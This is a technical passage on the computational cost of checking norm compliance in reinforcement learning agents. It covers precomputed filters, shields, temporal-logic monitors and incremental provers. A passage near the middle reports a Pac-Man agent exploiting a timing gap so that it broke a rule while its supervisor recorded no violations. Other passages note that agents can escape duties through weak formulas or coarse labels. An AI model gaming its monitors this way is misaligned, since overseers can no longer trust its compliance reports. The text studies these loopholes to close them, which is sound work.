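With k relevant labels and n actions, the filter has 2ᵏ × n entries, and each one takes a run of the prover. Here is the build time for an agent with five actions, at 1.1 ms per run on one processor core:

| Relevant labels | Entries | Build time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5,120 | 6 seconds |
| 20 | 5.2 million | 96 minutes |
| 30 | 5.4 billion | 68 days |

Each additional label doubles the time needed to compute the filter. For the merchant, which has eight actions, computing a filter over all 38 labels would take about 77 years. The experiment was feasible only because the program ignored the labels that the norms don't mention.

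The entries don't depend on each other, so many cores can compute them at once. A hundred cores would reduce the 68 days to about 16 hours, but adding ten more labels would raise the time on the same hundred cores to almost two years. At one byte per entry, the 30-label table also takes up 5.4 GB of memory, which is too much for many small robots.

A larger set of norms doesn't always need a larger table. Neufeld's environmentally friendly merchant has six norms, twice as many as the pacifist, but they mention only the three labels `at_tree`, `at_wood` and `has_wood`. Its filter would have 64 entries. Concepts such as "deforestation" and "environmentally friendly" add no entries, because the prover derives them from the labels and the action.

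If each entry and each live check takes one prover run, a full table saves computation only when the agent needs more checks than the table has entries. For an agent with 20 relevant labels that trains for a million steps, running the prover live in NGRL takes a million runs, while building the filter takes 5.2 million. The filter could still be worthwhile if the agent needs fast verdicts after deployment or if the designer expects to train many more agents.

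### Leaving out impossible label sets

Many of the 2ᵏ combinations never occur. Neufeld suggests removing them from the table if it is too large, but leaves this out of the algorithm for simplicity.

In the merchant's forest, a cell can contain at most one of a tree, wood, a rock or ore, so only five of the 16 combinations of these four labels can occur. Suppose the norms referred to these resources in the merchant's own cell and the four neighbouring ones, which makes 20 labels. The full table would have about a million label sets, but only 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 3,125 of them are possible. With eight actions at 1.1 ms per run, leaving out the impossible sets would cut the build time from about two and a half hours to 28 seconds.

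To do this, the designer has to know which combinations are impossible, either from the rules of the game or from a list of reachable states. Wrongly ruling out a combination leaves a gap in the table. Faulty sensors can also report impossible combinations, such as a tree and a rock in the same cell. The agent therefore needs a safe response when it finds no entry, such as running the prover or stopping. Treating a missing entry as zero violations would permit every action.

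A designer can sometimes split the table as well. If two groups of norms share no conclusions, neither can affect what the prover derives from the other, and the total number of violations is the sum of the two counts. The pacifist and environmentally friendly norms together use five labels, so a joint filter for the merchant would have 256 entries. Two separate filters would have 32 and 64 entries, or 96 in total. For two independent groups of ten labels each and five actions, splitting would reduce the build time from 96 minutes to about 11 seconds.

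### Storing verdicts when they first come up

A program can start with an empty table instead of filling it in beforehand. When the agent needs a verdict, the program looks for an entry with the same relevant labels and action. If it finds one, it returns the stored number. Otherwise it runs the prover, stores the result and returns it. Programmers call this caching or memoisation.

Caching never takes more prover runs than either checking every step live or building the full table. With one check per step, a million-step training run needs at most a million prover runs, or about 18 minutes, even if the norms mention 30 labels and the full table would take 68 days. It usually needs far fewer, because agents keep returning to similar situations. Neufeld aims never to run the prover twice on identical theories, and computes all the verdicts up front as perhaps the simplest way to achieve this.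 The published experiment therefore doesn't show how many distinct situations a learning agent meets or how quickly new ones stop appearing.

The program must distinguish an unknown verdict from a verdict of zero. Neufeld's dissertation describes this problem in an earlier version of the method, in which the agent records violation counts for the state-action pairs it visits during training. Every count starts at zero, so an action the agent never tries in a given state looks compliant after training. A cache avoids this by leaving each entry empty until the prover has run.

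Caching is less suitable for real-time operation. The prover must still run on each new situation, and after long training, new situations are likely to be unusual ones, such as an accident on the road ahead, where a late verdict could do the most harm. A designer could use the cache during training and then, before deployment, run the prover on situations the agent could plausibly meet but hasn't yet. The agent would still need a fallback for situations the designer didn't foresee.

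### Replacing the table with a decision diagram

A decision diagram can store a simple pattern that covers thousands of combinations, where a table would store each combination separately. It is like a flowchart in which each box tests one label and the final boxes contain the answers. For fighting, the merchant's diagram first tests `at_danger`. If `at_danger` is false, the answer is 0. If it is true, the diagram tests `attacked`, and the answer is 1 if `attacked` is false and 2 if it is true. For unloading, the diagram tests only `at_danger`, because the answer is the same whether or not bandits are attacking.

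The diagram also merges identical parts. For example, a norm might forbid a robot to continue when at least three of 30 hazards are present. The table would have to list more than a billion label sets. A diagram that tests the hazards one by one needs at most three boxes for each hazard, one for each possible count so far (zero, one or two), so it has fewer than 100 boxes in total. A third hazard leads straight to the answer, and a lookup takes at most 30 tests.

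Compressing a finished table in this way saves memory but no prover runs, since the program has already computed every entry. To avoid the runs, a compiler has to build the diagram directly from the rules. For the pacifist merchant, it could reason as follows:

- The duty to stay out of danger always applies, so there is a violation when `at_danger` holds.
- The duty to negotiate applies when `at_danger` and `attacked` both hold.
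- Under attack, only `unload` counts as negotiating, so there is a second violation when both labels hold and the action isn't `unload`.

Adding the two conditions gives the number of violations for all 32 entries without listing any of them. Exceptions and priorities make the conditions longer. If the ore rule and the duty to negotiate block each other, for instance, the second condition must also require that the merchant has no ore. The compiler also needs a way to handle rules whose conditions depend on each other circularly.

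The diagrams aren't always compact, because their size can depend heavily on the order in which they test the labels, and for some functions it grows exponentially whatever the order. Circuit verification has long used decision diagrams, as has probabilistic model checking, which computes how likely a system is to reach particular states. Neufeld's experiments don't use them, so how well they compress realistic sets of norms is an open question. Laws with many local rules and few interactions seem like good candidates, since each rule depends on only a few labels.

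### Shields look further ahead

The filter is inspired by shielding, a technique for keeping reinforcement learning agents safe. A shield, like the filter, is a precomputed restriction on the agent's actions. To build one, engineers need a formal definition of what counts as unsafe and a model of the environment, usually simplified, that includes which states can follow each action. The shield then blocks any action that could lead to an unsafe state later, or any action that is too likely to do so.

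Neufeld's self-driving car on the one-way road shows the difference. A simple shielding algorithm works backwards. It marks the private road as a bad state, then marks the one-way road as bad too, because the car has no legal option there. The junction before the one-way road still has at least one other acceptable turn, so the algorithm leaves the junction unmarked and blocks only the turn into the one-way road. A filter would have a zero for that turn, because the turn itself breaks no rule.

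The same limitation applies to the merchant. With the three pacifist norms, stepping from a safe cell into a dangerous one scores zero, because `at_danger` becomes true only after the move. A designer could add rules under which moving towards a neighbouring dangerous cell counts as entering danger. These rules would cover only one step ahead, and they would add four labels, one for each direction, increasing the filter from 32 entries to 512.

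A strict shield against danger would leave the merchant with no permitted action, because the merchant can't avoid the first dangerous area and the shield would mark every state from the start to that area as bad. The filter distinguishes one violation from two, so the merchant can still choose the less bad option. Unlike the filter, a shield also needs a model of how the environment behaves. The filter's 32 entries for the merchant are valid on any map, with any number of bandits, as long as the labels and norms stay the same.

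The computation a shield needs grows mainly with the number of states, while the computation a filter needs grows with the number of relevant labels. This could favour filters in large environments with few norms. Large environments are also a wider difficulty in this field. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) observe in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* that promising methods for norm-sensitive agents tend to suit modest state spaces, and that versions are lacking for deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network replaces the table of Q-values. A filter can supply verdicts to both tabular and deep agents, but a deep agent still has to learn from them, and something has to extract the labels from its camera images or other raw input.

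Engineers could also combine the two techniques. The filter would identify which state-action pairs violate norms, and a shielding algorithm would search backwards from those pairs for the decisions that lead to them. The combination would again need a model of the environment, but the prover would run only once for each label set and action.

### Working only on the states ahead

Online shielding reduces the computation that shields need by analysing states while the agent runs. Könighofer and colleagues introduced it in 2021 in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* and tested it on a two-player version of the computer game Snake. While the agent carries out one decision, the program works out which states the agent could be in at its next decision. It then analyses how safe the actions available in each of those states are in the near future, so that the answer is ready when the agent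 arrives. The program never analyses the vast majority of states, but it looks only a limited distance ahead and may run out of time if decisions follow each other quickly.

The same schedule could work for normative verdicts, although Snake tests only collision avoidance. Suppose Pac-Man has just chosen a move and each of the two ghosts can go in up to four directions, giving at most 16 possible next states. With five actions in each state, the prover would need up to 80 runs, or 88 ms at 1.1 ms each. Checking the next state only after Pac-Man reaches it would take five runs, or 5.5 ms. Looking ahead takes up to 16 times as much computation, but the verdicts are ready when Pac-Man arrives.

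With a new decision every 20 ms, one core couldn't finish 88 ms of work in time, and even five cores would have little room for slow runs. A cache would help a lot, because many of the 16 states have the same relevant labels. If both ghosts are far away, for example, all 16 may share a single label set, which is probably already in the cache. The program then only has to run the prover when a possible next state has a combination of labels that isn't in the cache.

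### When stored verdicts go wrong

Changing a norm makes stored verdicts unreliable, as it would have in Waldner and colleagues' robot experiment. Rebuilding the merchant's 32 entries takes less than half a second by the published figure, but rebuilding the table for an agent with 30 relevant labels could take weeks. The designer may be able to keep part of the table. Adding the ore rule, for instance, leaves all 32 existing entries correct for a merchant without ore, so the prover only has to compute 32 new ones for a merchant with ore. This works when the labels directly show whether the new rule's condition is met. The designer would have to recheck every entry after adding a norm that applies everywhere.

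If the designer expects a change, a label can represent it. A label for "the night-time rules are in force" would let one table cover both day and night, but would double its size. In OCC, the designer only has to replace the table for the agent to follow the new norms. In NGRL, an agent that learned from the old verdicts still has the old norms in its Q-values and, according to Neufeld's dissertation, must be retrained from scratch.

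Wrong labels produce wrong verdicts, just as they do with a live prover. Labels can also be too coarse. If they record that the merchant has ore but not whose it is, the agent gets the same verdict for its own ore as for someone else's.

A learning agent may even find and exploit such gaps. In the dissertation, Neufeld trained Pac-Man in a small maze while the supervisor removed non-compliant actions, and left the supervisor on after training. Pac-Man still ate the ghost about 0.14 times per game, and the supervisor reported no violations. The agent had learned to exploit the timing gap from the blue-ghost variant. It reached the power pellet at the same moment as the ghost, while the supervisor's facts still showed the ghost as not scared. After Neufeld added a rule that kept Pac-Man away from the pellet, it ate no ghosts. A filter built in advance from the same facts would have the same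 loophole, and building it would not reveal the problem, because each entry would be correct for its labels.

Continuous quantities, such as speed and distance, don't fit directly into a table of true-or-false labels. A fixed speed limit needs only one label, which records whether the car is above 50 km/h. A rule about safe following distance is harder because the required distance increases with speed. The designer could divide speed and distance into 16 ranges each, which takes eight labels and 256 combinations, but verdicts near the boundaries would be approximate. Or ordinary code could check the distance against the speed and produce one label, `too_close`. This keeps the table small and the verdict precise, but it moves part of the legal judgement from the norms into the code that produces the labels, where a lawyer reviewing the rules wouldn't see it. Using the live prover instead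 wouldn't solve this, because propositional DDL has no numbers either.

The filter also fails when compliance depends on the past. Two robots may be in the same place with the same labels, but one has promised to deliver a parcel by noon and the other hasn't. A table indexed by the present labels gives both the same verdict. The designer can add a label for each relevant past event, such as `promised_delivery`, but each one doubles the number of label sets. The system also has to switch these labels on and off at the right moments and track the time left before each deadline.

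## Monitors that update with each step

A monitor can check a norm that depends on the past by keeping a small summary of the run so far. At each step it updates the summary, reports any violation and discards the step. A program that instead reread the whole run at every step would read about 500 billion steps in total over a million-step run. Updating earlier results rather than starting over could also speed up the prover, because the facts about an agent's situation often change little from one step to the next.

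### A language for norms over time

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for conditions on a sequence of steps, which computer scientists first used to specify programs that may run forever. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, study the version for runs that end, LTLf, which suits an agent that learns in episodes. An LTLf formula combines labels with "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬), "if … then" (→) and temporal operators. At any given step of a run:

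- X φ ("next") holds if there is a next step and φ holds there.
- N φ ("weak next") holds if φ holds at the next step or the run ends here.
- F φ ("eventually") holds if φ holds now or at some later step.
- G φ ("always") holds if φ holds now and at every later step.
- φ U ψ ("until") holds if ψ holds now or at some later step, and φ holds at every step before that one.

In the examples below, a step consists of the labels that hold, the agent's action, and anything these count as. For example, an attacked merchant unloading its goods counts as negotiating, so `negotiate` holds at any step where this happens.

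Some formulas require less on a finite run than on an infinite one. On an infinite run, G F `at_gate` requires a patrolling robot to keep returning to the gate. De Giacomo and Vardi point out that on a finite run it only requires the robot to be at the gate at the last step, so a robot that stayed away all night until then would comply. Conditional duties keep their usual meaning, so G(`asked` → F `at_gate`) still requires a visit to the gate after every request.

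LTLf also can't express rules that depend on whether a step is odd or even, such as a duty to rest every second day that leaves the other days open. De Giacomo and Vardi propose LDLf, which extends LTLf with regular expressions and can express such patterns. Deciding whether any run satisfies an LDLf formula is still PSPACE-complete, as it is for LTLf.

### Turning a norm into an automaton

Suppose the merchant must negotiate within two steps of being attacked. In LTLf this is

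G(`attacked` → (`negotiate` ∨ X `negotiate` ∨ X X `negotiate`)).

Every LTLf formula has an equivalent deterministic finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states and a table that gives the next state for each combination of labels. Four states are enough for this norm. The merchant starts in "Clear", and the other states are named for the number of steps it has left to negotiate.

| Current state | Merchant negotiates | Attacked, doesn't negotiate | Neither |
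|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Clear | Two left | Clear |
| Two left | Clear | One left | One left |
| One left | Clear | Violated | Violated |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

After a second attack, the automaton still only has to track the earliest deadline, because a merchant that negotiates in time for the first attack is also in time for the second.

Here are two runs, with the state after each step:

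| Step | Compliant run | State | Violating run | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | walks east | Clear | walks east | Clear |
| 2 | attacked, tries to escape | Two left | attacked, fights | Two left |
| 3 | attacked, tries to escape | One left | walks east | One left |
| 4 | attacked, unloads | Clear | extracts ore | Violated |

After step 2, the second merchant could comply only if it was attacked again, because fighting had ended the attack and unloading counts as negotiating only during an attack. The automaton does not report the violation until step 4, because it contains the norm but no model of the game.

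The designer also has to decide whether ending the episode while the duty is pending violates the norm. With X, a merchant that reaches the market in the state "One left" has violated it. Replacing X with N would excuse the merchant. Both versions use the same table and differ only in the states where a run may acceptably end. The choice matters because a learning agent could discover that the weak version, N, lets it escape the duty by finishing quickly.

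Once the table exists, checking takes one lookup per step, however long the run has been. The monitor stores only its current state, which takes two bits because there are four states. A deadline of k steps needs k + 2 states, so a 600-step deadline needs only 602.

The monitor's state can also serve as a label for the other norms. With a label for "One left", a norm in defeasible deontic logic (DDL) could forbid the merchant from doing anything but negotiating when its time is nearly up. The designer doesn't have to write separate code to switch the label on and off, but the label still doubles the number of label sets in a filter.

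"Violated" is permanent here because nothing later in the run can make an "always" formula true again. To count violations, the designer would have the automaton return to "Clear" after reporting each one. Modgil, Oren and colleagues use a more flexible scheme for business contracts in *Monitoring Compliance with E-Contracts and Norms*. They represent each norm as a small transition network, with conditions for when the norm takes effect and when it expires. An achievement norm requires something by a deadline. In their example, a buyer who hears that goods are in stock must cancel within seven days, or accept the order and have the finance department pay. A maintenance norm, such as the duty to drive on the left, applies throughout a period, and its status can switch between fulfilled and violated.

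Modgil and colleagues also require the parties to agree on who supplies the observations. If only the seller reported whether the money had arrived, it could withhold the report and have the buyer punished. A robot's monitor has a similar weakness because it can report only violations that appear in its labels.

### When the automaton is too large

Monitoring ten norms with a four-state automaton each takes ten small tables and ten lookups per step. Combining the automata into one could produce 4¹⁰ states, about a million, so running them separately is usually better.

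A single short norm can also need a huge table. Suppose a warehouse robot must have had its door locked exactly 20 steps before any inspection. An inspection could come at any step, so the automaton has to track whether the door was locked at each of the last 20 steps. It needs a separate state for each of the 2²⁰ possible patterns, again about a million.

In the worst case the number of states is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Formula rewriting, also called progression, shows where the two exponents come from. A rewriting monitor has no table. It stores the formula that the rest of the run must satisfy, and at each step it replaces this with a new one. To do so it separates what a formula requires now from what it requires later. For "until", Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On-the-fly Synthesis for LTL over Finite Traces*, give the rule

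φ U ψ ≡ ψ ∨ (φ ∧ X(φ U ψ)).

The formula "φ until ψ" holds if either ψ holds now, or φ holds now and the same formula holds from the next step. The monitor fills in the labels it has just seen, simplifies the formula, and removes one X (the "next" operator) from what is left.

Let D stand for the merchant's whole norm. If bandits attack and the merchant doesn't negotiate, the remaining requirement is D ∧ (`negotiate` ∨ X `negotiate`). If it doesn't negotiate at the next step either, the requirement becomes D ∧ `negotiate`, and after a third step without negotiating it becomes false. These formulas correspond to the automaton's states "Two left", "One left" and "Violated".

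The monitor has to simplify its formulas. If a second attack occurs in the state "Two left", the unsimplified result is D ∧ `negotiate` ∧ (`negotiate` ∨ X `negotiate`). The last part is redundant, because negotiating at the next step already satisfies it. A monitor that didn't remove it would treat the formula as a new state, and with more complicated norms it could accumulate longer and longer formulas.

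However long the run, each rewritten formula is built from a fixed set of parts of the original. If there are n parts, each true or false, they can take 2ⁿ combinations of values. Each combination makes a formula either true or false, so at most 2^(2ⁿ) formulas can differ in which combinations make them true. This limit is 256 for n = 3 and about 4.3 billion for n = 5.

Most formulas produce automata far smaller than this limit. *DeepDFA* (2026), which builds temporal logic into neural networks, describes the automata as often quite small in practice. The four-state table above is a typical example. But a norm written as a short sentence can still produce a large automaton.

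Rewriting creates only the states that a run reaches. The monitor can also save each formula and its successors, building part of the automaton as it runs. Xiao and colleagues build automata this way for synthesis, a harder problem in which a program searches for a strategy that satisfies the formula whatever the environment does. Their tool performed best overall in their comparison, although some other tools solved problems that it could not. These experiments support building states on demand, but they don't measure how quickly a monitor could rewrite a formula while an agent waits.

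### Looking backwards instead

A monitor can avoid pending requirements if the norm refers only to the past. Past-time logic replaces "next" with "previously" and "until" with "since". The formula φ S ψ holds if ψ held at some step up to and including the current one, and φ has held at every step after that.

Suppose the merchant may sell goods only if an inspector has checked its bag and it has picked up nothing since. The monitor can store the condition "¬`pickup` S `inspected`" as a single bit and update it at each step:

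cleared now = `inspected` now, or (no `pickup` now and cleared before).

The agent violates the norm if it sells while this bit is false. For a longer formula, the monitor keeps one bit for each part and updates the smaller parts before the larger ones that contain them. In *Online Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic Using Sequential Networks*, Ulus (2026) calls these linked updates a sequential network.

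This handles the warehouse robot easily. The monitor keeps 20 bits, one for whether the door was locked at each of the last 20 steps, and shifts them by one place at each new step. The automaton needs about a million states because those 20 bits have about a million possible combinations. The network calculates the next combination instead of looking it up in a table.

More generally, n bits have at most 2ⁿ combinations, so the size of the automaton for a past-time formula is at most exponential in the formula's length. De Giacomo et al. (2020), in *Pure-past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, describe this as an exponential improvement over LTLf. Past-time formulas can express exactly the same conditions as LTLf, but translating between the two can take a lot of computation. De Giacomo et al. conclude that one must write the condition in past-time form from the start to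 benefit.

This isn't difficult for many norms. The merchant's duty becomes "there is a violation if an attack at least two steps ago has gone unanswered since". Ulus argues that only formulas about the past are useful for live monitoring. A formula about the future may require the monitor to track exponentially many possibilities or delay its verdict, and a delayed verdict is of little use to a controller that has to act now. The drafting still takes some care, because a duty to reach the market eventually has no deadline, so a past-time monitor can report a breach only when the run ends.

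### Deadlines in metric logic

Metric temporal logic adds time limits to the operators. In its past-time version, the merchant's violation condition is

¬`negotiate` S[2:] (`attacked` ∧ ¬`negotiate`),

where [2:] means "at least two steps ago". One way to check it would be to store every attack with its time and search the list at each step. Ulus instead marks future steps in advance. When bandits attack at step 2 and the merchant doesn't negotiate, the monitor marks step 4 and every step after it as violations. An attack at step 3 would mark step 5 onwards, which the first mark already covers. If the merchant negotiates, the monitor erases the marks. To give a verdict it only has to check whether the current step has a mark.

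The monitor stores the marks as intervals, so here it needs just one number, the step at which the marks begin, even for a deadline of 600 steps. In the preprint of *Online Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic Using Sequential Networks*, Ulus (2019) states that the computation needed to update such a set is logarithmic when averaged over a long series of updates (amortised). The monitor makes one such update per step for each timed part of the formula.

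| Method | Work in advance | Work at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Automaton | Up to doubly exponential in the formula | One table lookup |
| Formula rewriting | Almost none | Rewriting and simplifying a formula that may grow |
| Past-time monitor | Proportional to the formula | One bit update for each part |
| Metric monitor | Proportional to the formula | As above, plus an interval update for each timed part |

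Ulus timed a C++ implementation called Reelay against two other monitoring tools, MonPoly and Aerial, on a 3.8 GHz six-core Xeon processor. The tests covered ten common kinds of condition, such as "p never occurs between q and r", each with short, medium and long time limits that differed by factors of ten. These are the total times for runs of a million steps:

| Tool | Fastest test | Slowest test |
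|---|---|---|
| Reelay | 0.23 s | 0.84 s |
| MonPoly | 4.8 s | 9.6 s |
| Aerial | 2.9 s | 363 s |

Reelay therefore took less than a microsecond per step. Elsewhere in the paper, Ulus lists times about half as long for the same conditions, which puts the throughput between one and ten million steps a second.

The condition most like the merchant's duty requires a response to every request within a time window. Reelay took 0.57 seconds with the shortest time limits and 0.45 with the longest. Aerial slowed from 5 seconds to 357 because it turns a time limit into a chain of single steps, which grows in proportion to the limit.

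At 0.84 microseconds per step, the monitor would take about 14 minutes to check a billion steps, while a billion prover runs at 1.1 ms each would take nearly 13 days. The comparison favors the monitor, which ran on a faster machine and had an easier task. It checked one fixed condition on labels supplied to it, whereas the prover has to work out which obligations apply and what counts as fulfilling them. Still, running one such monitor would slow a fast simulator that takes 10 microseconds per step by less than a tenth, while running the prover at every step would make each step about 111 times as long.

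Ulus also designed a test to slow Reelay down. It checks whether an event happened exactly b steps ago, as the warehouse norm does, and the event occurs at every other step. The marks then never join up into longer intervals, so the monitor has to store b/2 of them. With b = 6, a million steps took 0.39 seconds, and with b = 600 they took 10.5 seconds. This is still only about 10 microseconds per step, but it shows that a norm's exact wording can matter, since "exactly 600 steps ago" may be harder to monitor than "within 600 steps", which is easy.

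These are totals for whole runs, so they give the average time per step but not the longest. An amortised bound also allows an occasional update to take much longer than the rest. Anyone using such a monitor in a robot with a 20 ms deadline would have reason to measure the slowest updates too, although the deadline leaves a lot of room.

When labels rarely change, a monitor can save more time by processing each stretch of identical steps at once. Ulus tested this with a second version of Reelay that works on time intervals. It was three to five times slower than the step-by-step version when it received steps one by one. But when it received a million-step run as about 6,000 stretches, it took 0.02 seconds, compared with 0.10 for the step-by-step version. In another test, with 444,000 stretches, it took 0.51 seconds and the step-by-step version took 0.25.

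### Updating conclusions instead of deriving them again

A prover could exploit the same stability. When the merchant takes one step through a safe part of the forest, perhaps two or three of its labels change, and most conclusions from the previous step still hold. SPINdle still recomputes every conclusion at each call. An incremental reasoner would revise only the conclusions that the change affects.

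Such methods exist for Datalog, a rule language used for databases and program analysis. A Datalog engine repeatedly applies a program's rules to the facts until nothing new follows. Adding a fact is straightforward in the basic language because the engine only has to apply the rules that the new fact can trigger, then any rules that those conclusions trigger.

Removing a fact is harder, because a conclusion may have more than one source of support. Take three invented rules: a cell with bandits nearby is dangerous, a dark cell is dangerous, and in a dangerous cell the merchant must hide its ore. The merchant is in a dark cell with bandits nearby, and the bandits leave. A standard method called delete-and-rederive works in two passes:

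1. It withdraws everything that depended on the bandits, directly or indirectly. This removes both "dangerous" and the duty to hide the ore.
2. It checks whether each withdrawn conclusion has other support. The cell is still dark, so "dangerous" returns, and the duty to hide the ore returns with it.

The engine could instead count the ways of deriving each conclusion. "Dangerous" can be derived in two ways at first and in one after the bandits leave, so the engine keeps it and doesn't need to check anything that depends on it. But counting fails when rules support each other in a circle. If A follows from B and B follows from A, each still has a count of one after the fact that originally supported them is gone, so the engine wrongly keeps both. Delete-and-rederive withdraws both and doesn't restore them, because neither can be derived from the remaining facts.

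The event calculus applies a similar idea to facts that last over time. Its rules specify which events start a condition and which end it, and a condition continues until something ends it. For instance, a customer's order could start an obligation to deliver a parcel, and delivery or cancellation would end it. A simple implementation checks whether the obligation is in force by searching through all the events so far. Reactive versions store the period during which each condition holds. A new order opens a period and a delivery closes it, so the reasoner needs to process only the new event and its consequences.

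If reports of events arrive late, a reactive reasoner may have to revise its earlier conclusions, which it can do only if it has kept its history. Suppose the deadline was noon and the robot recorded a violation at 12:00. At 12:05 a message arrives showing that the customer cancelled at 11:50. The reasoner has to end the obligation at 11:50, then withdraw the violation and anything it derived from it, such as a duty to pay compensation.

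### Exceptions make updating harder

In basic Datalog, a new fact can only add conclusions, but when a norm has exceptions, a new fact can also remove one. Mirani's *Towards Incorporating Normative Requirements In Autonomous Systems Using Datalog* gives the example of a care robot that must open the window when the patient asks. If the patient is underdressed, the robot must instead leave the window shut and explain why. If the patient is also highly distressed, it must open the window after all.

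Suppose the three facts arrive one at a time. The request creates a duty to open the window. The news that the patient is underdressed cancels that duty and creates two others. The patient's distress cancels those two and restores the first. The reasoner has had to withdraw conclusions twice, even though no fact was removed.

Mirani compiles such rules into LTL and into Datalog programs for a fast engine called Soufflé. The compiler writes each exception into the conditions of the rule it overrides, so that the first duty applies only if the patient asks and is not underdressed. For monitoring, it adds a rule that reports a violation when the program derives a duty and the robot hasn't performed it. Mirani describes the performance as good but gives no timings. The method doesn't represent deadlines, and the paper doesn't describe updating conclusions from one step to the next.

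An incremental engine can handle such exceptions in layers. It first updates the facts about the patient, then the conclusions that depend on the absence of those facts, and so on up the layers. DDL is harder to update this way because two rules can block each other. For example, if an attacked merchant acquires somebody else's ore, the invented ore rule blocks the duty to negotiate. The engine must then withdraw the duty and any conclusion that depended on it. If one of those conclusions was blocking another rule, that rule can now apply and may block something else.

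An incremental DDL prover would therefore have to record what it had failed to prove as well as what it had proved. When a fact changed, it could withdraw the results of both kinds that depended on it, and run the ordinary proof procedure on that part of the theory. If the change affected almost everything, this would take longer than starting again.

Updating can save only a limited amount of time, because a fresh DDL run already takes linear time. If an average change affects a twentieth of the theory, updating can be at most about 20 times as fast as a fresh run. For a theory of 50 rules, fixed overheads such as starting the prover could outweigh the saving. A traffic code with thousands of rules would be a better candidate for updating.

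An incremental prover would also suit online compliance checking (OCC). Under the 2024 definition of a violation, the supervisor runs the prover once for each available action, on theories that describe the same state and differ only in the action. An incremental prover could draw the conclusions that depend only on the state once, then swap one action for another. Checking five actions might then take little more work than checking one, if most of the theory doesn't depend on the action.

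The supervisor's published results don't show whether this would work. Neufeld and colleagues found it faster to generate Pac-Man's constitutive rules afresh for each state than to load them all, but both methods prepared input for a prover that starts from scratch every time. An incremental prover would load every rule once, including one stating that if Pac-Man is in cell (2, 3) and a ghost is in cell (2, 4), the ghost is in range to the north. When Pac-Man moved, the prover would look up only the rules that mention his old and new positions.

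No published work appears to test incremental DDL reasoning inside a reinforcement learning agent. A useful experiment would compare it with both a cache and the live prover. If an agent keeps returning to the same label sets, a cache needs only one lookup each time, so an incremental prover could save little further computation.

### Can temporal logic express norms at all?

Writing every norm in LTL instead of DDL would allow compliance to be checked with temporal monitors, which are much faster than a prover. Guido Governatori, one of DDL's developers, has argued that LTL is the wrong language for norms, because "you must not steal" can be true of someone even when "you never steal" is false. Natasha Alechina and colleagues replied that LTL can still describe the runs in which nobody breaks a norm.

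In *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (PRIMA 2022), Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni conclude that both are right. They first prove that no LTL formula can stand for an obligation. Suppose a formula O meant "p is obligatory" and was true of exactly the runs that comply. Its negation would mean "p is not obligatory", which is a permission. Nobody can violate a permission, so every run complies with it. A run that complied with the obligation would then have to satisfy both O and its negation, which is impossible.

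The formula G(q → p) describes the runs that comply with a duty to do p whenever q holds. An agent or monitor can use it to avoid or detect violations, but not to answer other questions about the norms. For example, the logic can't represent a rule that anyone permitted to pick up wood is also permitted to cut it. A strong permission has to be written as an exception in the formula for some prohibition, and a counts-as norm has to be worked into every formula that uses the concept it defines. A person could do this by hand for a few norms, but would face the same difficulties as someone writing a table of penalties.

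Neufeld and colleagues therefore use a program that runs the DDL prover on every combination of labels. If the prover finds an unfulfilled obligation, the program adds a formula forbidding states with those labels. The formulas account for exceptions, priorities and counts-as norms because the prover has already applied them. As with the filter, the number of combinations doubles with each added label, but the program has to run only once, before training. The method covers only obligations that can be checked at a single moment, so a designer would still have to write deadlines in temporal logic by hand.

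Actions are also hard to express, because the formulas refer only to the labels of states, so the program has to describe an action by its effects. Extracting wood from a tree becomes "at a tree now, at wood in the next state". In one version of the environmentally friendly merchant, a merchant that already has wood may not extract more. But if wood is lying in the cell next to a tree, walking from the tree to the wood fits the same description, so the formula forbids this harmless walk too.

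Contrary-to-duty obligations are even harder. Neufeld and colleagues tried two ways to specify compliance for the pacifist merchant. One, full compliance, requires the merchant to obey every norm, including the ban on dangerous areas. The duty to negotiate then has no effect, because a fully compliant merchant is never in danger. The synthesised formula is equivalent to G ¬`at_danger`, and the merchant can't leave home because every route to the market begins with a dangerous area.

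Weak compliance accepts a violation if the merchant fulfils the resulting secondary duty, so the ban on danger has no effect. The formula requires only that the merchant, when in danger, has goods and then no longer has them. The best route under this formula goes through both dangerous areas, including the one the merchant could have avoided. Read literally, the formula also forbids entering a dangerous area with an empty bag, which none of the original norms requires. The normative supervisor produced the intended behaviour with the same norms.

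Neufeld and colleagues didn't train agents on these formulas. They picked out the best routes by hand because the shielding software they planned to use was still under development. The result still holds because it concerns what the formulas allow. However well it learned, an agent would stay at home under one formula and could walk into avoidable danger under the other.

A formula only sorts runs into acceptable and unacceptable ones. The pacifist merchant can't avoid one violation, so it needs some other reason to prefer one violation to two. In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) write a separate temporal formula for each kind of violation and attach a penalty to each formula, so that the penalties add up.

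## Using the prover during training only

Penalties also make it possible to run the trained agent without the prover. In norm-guided reinforcement learning (NGRL), the prover checks each move during training, and the agent learns Q-values that reflect the results. After training, the agent chooses its actions from those values alone, about as quickly as an agent with no norms.

### Learning to expect violations

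Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, gives the agent two reward functions. The ordinary one, R_x, measures success at the task. The other depends only on the prover's verdict:

R_N(s, a) = p if action a in state s violates the normative system N, and 0 otherwise,

where p is a fixed negative number. The 2022 version used the older, narrower test for violations, and Neufeld later switched to the 2024 definition.

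The agent learns a separate Q-value for each reward function and updates both after every move. Q_x(s, a) estimates the future reward for the task, and Q_N(s, a) estimates the future penalties, discounted in the same way. For example, suppose that p = −1, the discount factor is 0.9, and a merchant who enters a dangerous cell spends two steps there, one to end the attack and one to leave. The step into the cell breaks no norm, because the merchant is still in a safe cell when it makes the move. Each of the next two steps earns a penalty, so the step into danger has a Q_N of 0 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −1.71. A step on a route with no danger has a Q_N of 0. The trained merchant can therefore tell the two steps apart before it enters the cell, which the live supervisor and the normative filter cannot do because they check only a single moment.

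To choose an action, the agent:

1. keeps the actions with the highest Q_N;
2. takes the one among them with the highest Q_x.

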